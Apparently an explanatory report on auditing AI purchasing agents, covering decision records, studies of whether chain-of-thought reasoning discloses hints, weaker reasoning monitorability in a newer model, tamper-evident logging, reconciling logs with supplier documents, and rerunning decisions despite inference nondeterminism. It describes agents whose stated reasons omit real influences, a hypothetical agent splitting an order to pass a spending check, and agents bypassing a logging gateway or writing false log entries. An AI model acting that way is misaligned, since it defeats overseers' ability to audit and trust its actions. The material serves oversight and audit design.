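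The table is the useful part of the design for an auditor. Suppose a manager says that delivery takes "about three", meaning weeks, and the model enters 3 days. The algorithm will then calculate correctly but produce a bad policy. The auditor can find the mistake in one row of the table, but might otherwise blame the algorithm.

If a language model sets the quantity itself, the record needs more than its output. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models as inventory managers and found that most had biases like those of human buyers. One is a pull towards average demand, which they describe as

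*q* = *μ* + *α′*(*q*\* − *μ*),

where *q* is the order, *μ* the average demand, *q*\* the best quantity, and *α′* the fraction of the needed adjustment that the model makes. If average demand is 100, the best quantity is 140 and *α′* is 0.5, the model orders 120. An order for 120 units would look reasonable by itself. To detect the pull, an auditor has to calculate the best quantity for many orders, so the company must store the expected demand and the costs of surplus and shortage with each one.

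### A sample decision record

This compact record of the example order assumes that the language model received a forecast of 25 sales a day and returned a one-line reason with its choice. The identifiers and version numbers are invented.

| Part | Stored content | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Decision 8841, replenishment agent, configuration 31, 02:14 | Harness |
| Stock data | 420 on hand, 0 on order, 0 backorders; feed read up to event 5,011; stock record version 57 | Harness |
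| Other data | Quote A: $11.40, 21 days. Quote B: $12.00, 5 days. Forecast: 25 sales a day | Harness |
| Constraints | Per-order limit, version 7: $11,760 against $12,000, passed. Daily supplier limit, version 3: $11,760 against $20,000, passed on feed data | Harness |
| Logic for quantity | Formula code 4.2, reorder level 600, target 1,400, result 980 | Harness |
| Logic for supplier | Model and exact version, settings sent, hashes of the full context and tool definitions, raw output, supplier read from it: B | Harness |
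| Stated reason | "Stock would run out before A could deliver." | Language model |
| Action | Purchase order to B for 980 units at $12.00, total $11,760 | Harness |
| Result | Order accepted at 02:14; delivery and later stock levels to follow | ERP system |

The hashes refer to files that the company stores separately, since the full context may run to many pages. The record does not include the 02:08 order, which appears only in the ERP system's log.

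Wang and colleagues grade the links in such a record by their source. "Instrumented" links come directly from the software that runs the agent, "inferred" links are later judgments by a person or another model, and "declared" links are the agent's own reports. They consider declared links the weakest. The link between the stated reason and the choice of B is declared, because the only evidence for it is the model's own report.

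### Whether the agent's explanation is evidence

A purchasing manager would probably read the stated reason first, and it is correct at the forecast 25 sales a day. But that doesn't show that the model chose B for that reason. It might have chosen B because of where the quote appeared in the context, then generated a sentence that fitted the choice.

Researchers can test whether a model's text discloses what influenced its answer by adding something to the prompt that changes the answer, then checking whether the text mentions it. Many current models write a chain of thought, a working text that comes before the final answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's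 in 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases by one grading method and 82.6% by another. By the first method, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

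The results depend too much on the wording and the grader for any of these percentages to be applied to a purchasing agent. Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some of the switches may be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the omissions, though, and the types of hint that models left out are relevant to purchasing. One hint was a statement that the model had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation, much like a memory note that an agent bought from B last time. By the stricter method, models acknowledged this hint in their reasoning in only 35.5% of cases. The figure was 53.9% for an expert's supposed opinion, which resembles a director's known preference, and 79.4% for an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission.

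Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers that found an even larger contrast. The model reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor may therefore find suspicious influences on a purchase in the reasoning more often than ordinary ones, even though most influences are ordinary.

A company also loses information if it keeps only the final answer. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked for a single option, so the models had little reason to mention in the answer what had influenced them. Even a full reasoning text may not show how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion to Young's paper,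 cites a study that probed models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early and then kept generating reasoning.

### When the model names its main reason

Hints are an artificial kind of influence. The experiment closest to a choice between suppliers is in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026). Models chose between two drugs, two policies or two software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The model had to name its choice and the attribute that mattered most.

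To find out which attribute actually mattered, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices in 400 training problems, each shown in four arrangements and sampled three times:

logit(*p*) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ₖ*d*ₖ.

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *d*ₖ is A's advantage over B on attribute *k*, and *β*ₖ is the weight that the choices imply for that attribute. The product *β*ₖ*d*ₖ measures how strongly the attribute pushed the choice towards A. The driver is the attribute with the strongest push towards the predicted choice. For instance, if a model's past choices imply twice as much weight for delivery time as for price, a one-step advantage in delivery time outweighs a one-step advantage in price.

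On new problems, the fitted model predicted 80.4% of the choices, so the language models were far from choosing at random. But the attribute they named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning on the policy problems to 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without it on the software problems. Extended reasoning improved agreement for three of the four model families and lowered it for the fourth.

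Some of the mismatch may come from the researchers' statistical model, which gets a fifth of the choices wrong and so will also misidentify some drivers. The explanations were also not arbitrary, since the models almost never named an attribute when it was irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging among the four attributes. Their reasons were usually plausible, so the wrong ones are hard to spot by reading them.

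An agent may state a priority and not act on it. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), shopping agents named values such as sustainability in their reasoning and identified products that fitted them, but often chose whatever was on screen or discounted. An agent told to prefer low-emission carriers could likewise discuss emissions and still book the cheapest carrier.

### GPT-6 Astra

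Newer models do not necessarily make decisions easier to reconstruct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It concludes that auditing needs methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The finding deserves some weight because OpenAI had little to gain from publishing it.

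In some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers changed something in Astra's environment, such as adding a hint, and asked a second model to judge from Astra's reasoning whether the change had affected its answer. Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because it wrote less and more often left its reasoning empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length, except in two tests, where the change shifted its answers but its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change.

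Astra can also do more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Choosing between two quotes is easy by comparison, so a capable model may not need to write anything first. A justification it adds afterwards could then be unrelated to how it made the choice.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form and content of their reasoning. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. When researchers told Astra not to think about a trivia question, it filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. An auditor should therefore check the prompt for instructions about how to reason. If a company tells its agent to justify every choice by total cost, reasoning that cites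 cost is weak evidence that the agent based its choices on cost.

The results are mixed. In two tests, Astra's final answers cited the added information more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. OpenAI also found that monitors with access to the reasoning generally did much better than monitors limited to actions and outputs. Reasoning texts are therefore still worth storing, even though they are incomplete.

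### Hidden and summarised reasoning

A company that rents a model may not receive its reasoning, because several providers return only a summary or an encrypted version that the customer can't read. A model usually writes the summary too, so the summary can leave out a consideration that was in the full text. Even specialists may not get access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it did not have access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, according to OpenAI.

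The harness should save whatever the provider returns and label any summary as a summary. It should also save the request number and the number of reasoning tokens, which providers often report for billing. If the count is zero, the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so an explanation in the answer is not a report of earlier written steps. A company that expects disputes over large orders could ask for a contract that requires the provider to keep the full reasoning text for a set period.

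Future models may leave auditors less written reasoning to read. Astra uses "looped" Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's system card does not attribute any of Astra's increased control over its reasoning to changes in architecture.

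### The limits of feature-attribution scores

Feature-attribution scores explain a model's output without relying on the model's own words. They divide the output among the inputs by measuring how the output changes as each input moves from a baseline value to its actual value. Shapley values, a widely used version, average this change over every order in which the inputs could move. The scores then add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

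The choice of baseline can change the explanation entirely. The example formula shows this well because its logic is known. For inventory positions below 600 and with no backorders, it orders 1,400 minus stock on hand minus stock on order. Both baselines below give an order for 900 units, so in each case the scores have to explain the other 80:

| Baseline | Score for 420 on hand | Score for 0 on order | Total |
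|---|---|---|---|
| 400 on hand, 100 on order | −20 | +100 | +80 |
| 500 on hand, 0 on order | +80 | 0 | +80 |

Both rows are correct. With the first baseline, the on-order figure of 0 accounts for more than the whole increase. With the second, it scores zero, although this stale figure led to the needless purchase. An auditor who looked only at high-scoring inputs would then miss it.

When inputs contain much of the same information, as last week's sales and last month's sales do, two models can make nearly identical forecasts but have quite different scores for each input. The scores also describe only the model, so they can't show that the 02:08 order was missing.

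Computing scores for a language model usually requires either the weights, which hosted providers rarely share, or many more calls with parts of the prompt removed. Asking the model for scores is easier but doesn't seem to help. When Freedman and Toni had the same models rate each attribute's importance in a fresh conversation, the highest-rated attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time, about as often as when the models named one attribute.

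Attribution scores are still a quick way to notice that a forecasting model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a supplier's postcode. A company that keeps the weights and features doesn't need to store the scores, because an auditor can calculate them later with a suitable baseline. However, the company should store them if a person saw them before approving an order.

### What a stated reason is good for

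An auditor can check a stated reason against the state snapshot and the order, even if that reason was not the true cause of the decision. If the model had written that supplier A needs 31 days, the auditor would see the error because the quote gave 21. If the model recommended A in its stated reason but the order went to B, that suggests a fault in the harness or in the model's output.

Reasoning texts can also contain admissions. Suppose the agent's reasoning after the rejected $15,000 order had included "two smaller orders would pass the check". Together with the log of the rejection and the two $7,500 orders, this would be good evidence of deliberate splitting. Without such a sentence, the agent could still have split the order deliberately, because models often leave out what influenced them. To establish what caused a choice, an auditor has to change the inputs and see whether the choice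 changes.

If a person read the reason before approving the order, it is also direct evidence of what that person knew. A buyer who saw "Stock would run out before A could deliver" had grounds to approve the extra $588, even if the model chose B for some other reason.

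## Making the record complete and tamper-evident

Even if a company stores every field described so far, an outsider may have no reason to believe the records. An auditor needs to know whether anyone altered them, whether any are missing, and whether they were true when the software wrote them.

All three problems could affect the example order. An employee could change the stored on-order quantity from 0 to 800, so that the agent appears to have ignored the earlier purchase. The log could lack the 02:08 order. And the stored 0 matches what the feed returned but is wrong, because the company had 800 units on order at the time. Cryptography mainly helps detect alteration, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the log to find missing or false records.

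### Append-only storage and hash chains

Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels. At the lowest, people can edit entries without leaving a trace. At the second, append-only storage prevents a careless employee or a faulty program from changing or deleting old entries, though an administrator may be able to switch the restriction off or replace the whole file. The third level adds hash chains, and the fourth adds signatures.

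In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

*h*ₙ = H(*record*ₙ ‖ *h*ₙ₋₁).

H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value.

Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to calculate by hand. The toy function used here multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the order quantity and keeps the last three digits, starting from a hash of 0. The third order, for 150 units, is invented.

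| Record | Quantity | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (02:08) | 800 | 7 × 0 + 800 = 800 | 800 |
| 2 (02:14) | 980 | 7 × 800 + 980 = 6,580 | 580 |
| 3 (02:31) | 150 | 7 × 580 + 150 = 4,210 | 210 |

Suppose someone changes record 2 to 480 units. The calculation now gives 6,080, so the hash should be 080, but the log contains 580. If the person replaces that hash as well, record 3 no longer fits, because 7 × 80 + 150 gives 710 and the log contains 210. Deleting record 2 also breaks record 3. (The toy function is easy to fool, since 1,980 units would give the same hash as 980. With SHA-256, finding such a match is practically impossible.)

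If the last record in a three-record hash chain is deleted, the chain still passes verification because records 1 and 2 still fit together. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports this weakness in a short test of its own log. The check caught changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool and arguments, but missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed the last event.

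These results contradict the claim in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has cut the log short. Recalculation can confirm this only if the auditor already knows the last hash or the number of records.

### Why someone else must hold a digest

A person who controls the whole log can change record 2 and then recalculate every later hash. The chain becomes 800, 080, 710, and passes every check. Recalculating the hashes for even a million records takes a computer very little time.

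An auditor can detect the change only if someone outside that person's control kept the old final hash, 210, which is a digest of the log up to that point. By comparing 210 with the new final hash, 710, the auditor can tell that the log has changed, but not where. Several digests from different dates would narrow down the location.

A digest also exposes a company that shows one version of its log to its auditor and another to a supplier. Each version is internally consistent. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither hash chains nor batching detected any of ten such forks, while comparison with outside digests detected all ten.

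A time-stamping authority could sign the digest together with the current time, a transparency log could add it to a list that outsiders can inspect, or a public blockchain could store it on many computers that no single party controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues, who built a blockchain version, consider write-once storage and a hash chain enough for an internal audit. They see a case for the blockchain when two parties have not agreed in advance on whom to trust, but concede that the other services may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed. A company and its regular supplier usually have a contract, in which they could name a time-stamping service. The company could also print the latest digest on each purchase order, which would leave dated copies with all its suppliers.

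Cost need not rule out recording event digests on a blockchain. From a test network, Bindschaedler and colleagues project that recording one digest for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

Records have no outside protection until the next digest leaves the company. If a batch closes after 100 events and the agent logs one event a second, the wait is less than two minutes. A purchasing agent that logs 20 events a day would take five days to fill a batch, so its digests should go out at fixed times instead. A digest sent at 06:00 proves that the 02:14 record existed in that form by 06:00, but someone could have edited the record between those times.

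### Merkle trees and signatures

An auditor needs the records in sequence to check a hash chain, but a Merkle tree lets the company prove that one record belongs to the log without showing the others. For a batch of four records, the software hashes each one, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and finally hashes those two results into a single root. Someone checking record 2 needs only that record, the hash of record 1, the combined hash of records 3 and 4, and the root. For a batch of 1,024 records, they need only ten hashes in addition to the record and the root.

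Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the contents of each event with its own key and give the auditor only the keys for the events under examination. This would suit a dispute with supplier B over its order, but the decision record for that order also contains supplier A's price, so the company would have to log the two quotes as separate records. The company can later make old contents unreadable by destroying their keys, which leaves the chain intact, but it must also destroy the batch key from which the software derives the individual keys.

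The software digitally signs a record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that content. This stops outsiders from forging records, but the company can still sign a replacement because it holds the private key. It can hardly deny signing an order, though, if supplier B already has the signed copy.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
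|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage | Nobody changed an entry by ordinary means | What an administrator did |
| Hash chain | The records fit together in this order | Deletion at the end, or a complete rewrite |
| Merkle tree | A record belongs to the batch with this root | Whether this is the original root |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed this content | When, and whether the content is true |
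| Outside time stamp | The digest existed by this time | Any change before this time |

Nian and colleagues add that a company can't repair an unprotected log by signing it later, because the signature says nothing about earlier edits.

### Who should write the log

The agent should not write its own log, because a language model can leave out an action or describe one that never happened. The harness is a better choice, but its log can also be incomplete or false. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log worked correctly but flagged none of them, because it protects whatever the software writes, including false entries. A log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

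A company can keep a log outside the agent by placing a separate gateway between the agent and the ERP system. The gateway receives each request, records it, checks it and passes it on. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the ERP system. If the replenishment agent also has its own ERP password, it can place an order that the gateway never receives. The auditor should therefore list every account that can create purchase orders and ask who or what uses it. Because an agent can bypass the recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. They also warn that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker takes over the computer that runs the recorder.

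Records can also disappear without any attack. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured record loss when several processes write to one log at the same time. With two writers, 9.66% of records vanished without an error message, and with eight writers, 31.32% did. Some writes also left damaged lines, which the reading software skipped silently unless it counted them separately. Sending all entries through a single writer, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do, avoids these collisions.

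### Two designs for the log's contents

A gateway log would show the order for 980 units but not who approved the agent that placed it. In the design by Ojewale and colleagues, people enter approvals and waivers into the same log where small programs report events such as training runs, deployments and configuration changes. A hash chain protects the log, and auditors use separate tools to verify, filter and export it. Every event has the same core fields: an identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, the details, the previous and current hashes, and optionally a signature. A company can add rules, such as requiring an approval before any deployment.

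An auditor could use such a log to establish that configuration 31 was live at 02:14 and who had authorised it. Nian and colleagues object that the log tracks a model's lifecycle but not the steps of an agent's run, such as tool calls and retries.

The record format of Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, supplies those steps. The harness writes a record whenever data move between the agent's context, its memory and the outside world. The fields cover:

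- the kind of transfer, the step, the session, the time and the previous record's hash
- the component that acted, the person or organisation responsible, and the approval it relied on
- identifiers and hashes of what went in and what came out, with labels for how trustworthy and how sensitive each item is
- the checks that ran, their results, and whether code or a model performed them
- for actions and rollbacks, identifiers of the saved states of the agent and its environment

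The format also records how many times the agent has used each approval. If a manager approves one order for 980 units and the agent places it twice, the count is 2.

### Logging before and after the action

The gateway can record an order before sending it to the ERP system, after sending it, or both. The choice matters if the software crashes between the two steps.

| When the gateway writes | What a crash can leave behind |
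|---|---|
| Only after the action | An order in the ERP system with no record |
| Only before the action | A record that looks the same whether or not the order went out |
| Before and after | An opening entry with no closing entry |

Writing twice is the safest option, because an auditor who finds an opening entry without a closing one knows exactly which order to look up in the ERP system. It also helps the agent after a restart. Suppose the gateway crashes just after the ERP system accepts the order for 980 units. An agent that doesn't find a completed order may place it again. If both attempts carry the decision number 8841, the ERP system can reject the second as a duplicate.

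The company also has to decide whether the gateway should refuse orders while the log is unavailable or let them through unrecorded. Refusing is usually better in purchasing, where most orders can wait an hour. *Mandato* (2026) describes a plan to test such a system by restarting the gateway and interrupting its decision service, then counting the calls that lack a record. The target is a record for every call, but the paper does not yet report results.

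### How much time this takes

Aegis, the interception tool by Nian's group, signs its records and links them in a hash chain. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured its delay over 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A chart in the same paper gives slightly different figures.

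The listed parts of the delay are reading the call, sending it to the gateway, classifying it and checking the policies. The figure may therefore leave out signing, though including it would probably make little difference. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds, mostly to verify signatures. The recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 0.05 milliseconds per event, and its records take up 512 bytes each, excluding the full contents.

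The delay hardly matters for purchasing. An agent that makes 20 tool calls per order would lose about 0.17 seconds at the median, while the data feed runs minutes late and the goods take 5 or 21 days to arrive. Human review takes far longer. Aegis suspends the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides on a risky call.

Warehouse control can be much faster. On a conveyor that moves at 2 metres a second, a parcel travels about 3 centimetres in 14.7 milliseconds, which a sorter can probably allow for. A motor controller that must respond every 10 milliseconds can't wait for a gateway, because the median delay would use most of each cycle. Aegis also limits each agent to 100 requests a minute, but a sorter that handles 10,000 parcels an hour needs about 167. Such equipment can keep its records in local memory and send them in batches, but a crash will destroy any that haven't been sent.

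### Finding missing records

Suppose the company claims that its agents never spent more than $20,000 in one day with one supplier. Two authenticated orders to supplier B totaling $21,360 are enough to disprove this. A log that contains only the $11,760 order doesn't prove the claim, because the log would look the same if someone had left out the 02:08 order. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* makes the general argument that signatures, hash chains and outside digests of the entries a company submits can't establish that it kept to a rule. For that, the auditor needs independent records that would show any violation.

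Numbering records consecutively is a simple way to find some of the missing ones. If the log goes from 8840 to 8842, record 8841 is missing. The gateway has to assign the number when the request arrives, because if it numbers only the records it succeeds in writing, a lost record leaves no gap. Databases also skip numbers when a transaction fails, so the gateway should enter each unused number as void. To reveal deletions at the end of the log, it can send the latest number outside the company with each digest. Sequence numbers can't reveal orders that bypassed the gateway, because those orders were never numbered.

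### Matching the log to other people's records

An order that leaves no trace in the agent's log usually leaves traces elsewhere:

| Document | Who creates it | For the order at 02:14 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The company's ERP system | 980 units at $12.00 |
| Order confirmation | Supplier B | 980 units, with a delivery date |
| Goods receipt | The warehouse | The number of units counted |
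| Invoice | Supplier B | $11,760 |
| Payment | The company's bank | $11,760 to supplier B |

Three-way matching, the usual check on an invoice, compares it with the order and the warehouse's receipt. An auditor can test the log by adding the agent's decision record to this comparison.

Tests for missing records should start outside the agent's log. Suppose the log lacks the 02:08 order. An auditor who starts from the log will pick the order for 980 units, find all five documents and conclude that everything matches. If the auditor starts from supplier B's invoices instead, one of them, for 800 units and $9,600, will have no decision record. Starting from the log helps find the opposite problem, a record of an order that never existed.

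These documents are the strongest check on a false log because other people create and keep them. An administrator with full access could delete the 02:08 order from the agent's log and the ERP system and recalculate every hash. Supplier B would still have its confirmation and invoice, the carrier its delivery note, and the bank its record of the payment. The warehouse would also hold 800 units with no matching purchase record. To hide the purchase, the administrator would need help from people in several organisations, including some who need these documents to get paid.

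Copies kept inside the company are weaker evidence than records held by its suppliers. If a supplier emails a confirmation and the company's ERP system stores it, the administrator who can edit the agent's log can also edit the confirmation, so the auditor should ask the supplier directly. The auditor should also ask the supplier for a list of all the company's orders in the period, because a request to confirm one order will not reveal others. A goods receipt is not independent evidence if an agent filled it in from its own order.

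*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a digital version of such outside evidence, in which the party that receives an agent's request signs a receipt. It warns that a set of genuine receipts may still be incomplete, because the operator of the log that holds them may fail to return one or the company may search the wrong log. Its remedies include downloading the whole log and sending each receipt to several independent logs.

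Matching has practical limits. Supplier B may deliver 980 units in two shipments and send one invoice, so the software has to compare totals as well as individual documents. Invoices can arrive weeks after the order, too late to prevent a duplicate purchase but still useful to an auditor. A decision not to buy produces no invoice to match.

Outside documents also show what the company bought, but not what data its agent had. Supplier A can confirm that it quoted $11.40, but neither supplier can confirm that the feed showed 0 units on order at 02:14, because that figure exists only in the company's own systems. The auditor can compare the decision record with the data feed's log, and the comparison is stronger evidence if different people administer the two.

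## Running a past decision again

Suppose the auditor has a complete decision record for the example order and good reason to trust it. Supplier A, whose quote was $588 lower, asks whether the agent would choose supplier B again. Someone has to run the decision again to find out, and the answer depends on which parts are run anew and which come from storage.

### What each method can prove

Most audit questions need only reconstruction, because the stored records already contain the answer. Replay and rerun take more work and answer narrower questions.

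| Method | What runs again | A question it can answer | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Nothing | Did the two orders to supplier B exceed $20,000? | Whether the same code or model would do the same again |
| Replay | The harness, using stored model outputs and tool results | Did the harness turn the model's answer into the right order? | Whether the model would give that answer again |
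| Rerun | The model or solver, from the stored state | How often does the model choose B on these quotes? | What the model did at 02:14 |

A single mismatch in a replay is worth investigating. If the replay produces an order for 890 units instead of 980, the model can't be the cause, because the replay doesn't run it. The company may be running a different version of the code, the record may be incomplete or altered, or the code may depend on something that nobody stored, such as the time of day.

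Replay fails when the code requests something the record lacks. If the company has since added a credit check on suppliers, the new code will request a rating that didn't exist at 02:14. Khatchadourian (2026) points out in *Replayable Financial Agents* that a list of stored responses is not enough once an agent makes different requests, so the test needs a rule for unmatched requests. In an audit, the safest rule is to stop and report the mismatch, since a live response would mix today's data into the old decision.

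Only a rerun on frozen data can test the decision as the agent faced it. The live feed would now include the 800 units from the 02:08 order, and both quotes might have expired, so a rerun on live data would test the company's current system. The auditor also has to replace the purchasing tool with a dummy that records orders without sending them. Otherwise, the agent could buy 19,600 units over 20 reruns.

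### Why the same input can give different answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token at each step. The software that runs the model normally picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. If the next token decides the supplier, and supplier A has a probability of 15% and supplier B 85%, the same prompt will lead to A in about one run in seven. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one.

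Setting a model's temperature to 0 should in theory remove all variation from its output, but in practice it doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which the open-weight model Qwen3-235B was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

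The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

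Thinking Machines found that repeated requests can get different results mainly because the batch size changes. A common explanation is that a graphics processor does many calculations at once and adds the results in whatever order they finish, but a processor that repeats the same calculation on the same data normally gets a result identical to the last digit. A server handles requests from many users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how it divides up the additions. The content of the other requests doesn't enter the answer, but their number can change its rounding. The choice of supplier at 02:14 could therefore depend on how busy the provider's server was, which a customer normally can't see and so can't record.

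These rounding differences are tiny and change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. But one changed token can change everything after it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) ran 350 requests through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in varying batches. The outputs often matched for hundreds of tokens, but diverged quickly after the first difference. An agent that writes a long analysis before naming a supplier therefore probably has more chances to reach a different answer than one that writes only "A" or "B".

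### Updated and retired models

A provider can also change a model's weights or the software that runs it without changing its name, so even an exact version name is only the provider's report of what ran. Khatchadourian followed *Replayable Financial Agents* with *DFAH-Bench* (2026), which tested two hosted models. The responses carried the same model names as the requests, but *DFAH-Bench* still lists the weights behind each request as unverified.

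A company can check for unannounced model updates by rerunning a few stored decisions every week. If the model chose B in 17 of 20 reruns last week and in 6 of 20 this week, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test can't identify what changed, and it will miss small changes.

Providers also retire hosted models, often within a few years, while US sanctions rules require records of covered transactions to be kept for ten. Once the provider switches off the model that chose supplier B, the company can no longer rerun the decision. Rerunning it on the successor shows only what the successor would choose. If the model's weights are publicly available, the company can avoid this problem by storing them with the software that runs them. If the model is hosted, the company can rerun its most important decisions before the retirement date and keep the results.

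Reconstruction and replay still work after a model is retired, because neither needs the model. This is a strong reason to store the model's raw outputs when it makes the decision.

### Making a model's output repeatable

Engineers can remove the variation caused by batch size. Thinking Machines did so with batch-invariant computation, in which the server adds the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests it is handling. Its engineers had to rewrite normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which all involve long sums. With the new code, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

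The fixed order is slower because the server can no longer divide the work in whichever way is fastest. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code. The engineers had not tried hard to make the batch-invariant software fast.

Gond and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, object that the batch-invariant approach slows every request in a batch, even if only one needs a repeatable answer. They tested SGLang, a program for running language models that has adopted this approach. With 11 simultaneous requests, it generated 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower mode, and the speed fell to 415 tokens a second.

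Their alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens in the usual fast way. The same model then recomputes them in groups of fixed size, so the additions happen in the same order each time. If the two versions match, the software releases the tokens. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards the fast version's later ones and continues from there. Only requests marked as needing a repeatable answer go through this check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens a second.

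In larger tests, SGLang's repeatable mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. With every request marked, LLM-42 was faster than the repeatable mode on seven of eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. LLM-42 is still a prototype, and the researchers measured its speed on only one small model. Each check also briefly pauses all other requests.

Both methods require control of the server. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can use them, but a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider to offer something similar. The extra seconds would probably be acceptable for purchasing agents, and with LLM-42 a company could mark only the decisions above a certain amount.

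For an audit, the repeatable mode has to be on when the agent makes the original decision. If the company switches it on later, the reruns will agree with one another but may not match the original answer, which the server calculated with different rounding. The auditor also needs the same type of processor, the same software versions and, if the agent used sampling, the same seed.

If a model is repeatable, rerunning it with the same seed always gives the same answer. An auditor who gets B in 20 such runs learns no more about how close the decision was than from one run. To measure how strongly the model tends towards B, the auditor has to use a different seed for each run.

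### How often agents repeat a decision

Replayable Financial Agents used two invented financial tasks. As in purchasing, the agent looked up data and then chose among a few actions. It handled compliance alerts in one task, and in the other it dealt with errors in trading data by fixing the record, quarantining it or escalating it to a person. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 runs from 12 combinations of model and task. The paper calls the repeated runs "replays", but they are reruns in the sense used here because the models generated new answers each time.

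Two runs can match at one level of detail and differ at another. The first two columns of the table below follow the paper, and the third applies its levels to a purchase.

| Level | What has to match | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The final choice | One run chose A and another chose B |
| Tool set | Which tools the agent called | One run skipped the sanctions check |
| Tool sequence | The tools, their order and any repeats | One run checked the contract only after ordering |
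| Arguments | The inputs to each call as well | One run asked for a quote for 890 units instead of 980 |
| Results | The returned values as well | The same request returned a different price |

The logs in this study allowed comparisons only of decisions, sets of tools and tool sequences. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run on 84% of the data-error cases. It used the same set of tools in every run on 56% of them, and the same sequence on 26%.

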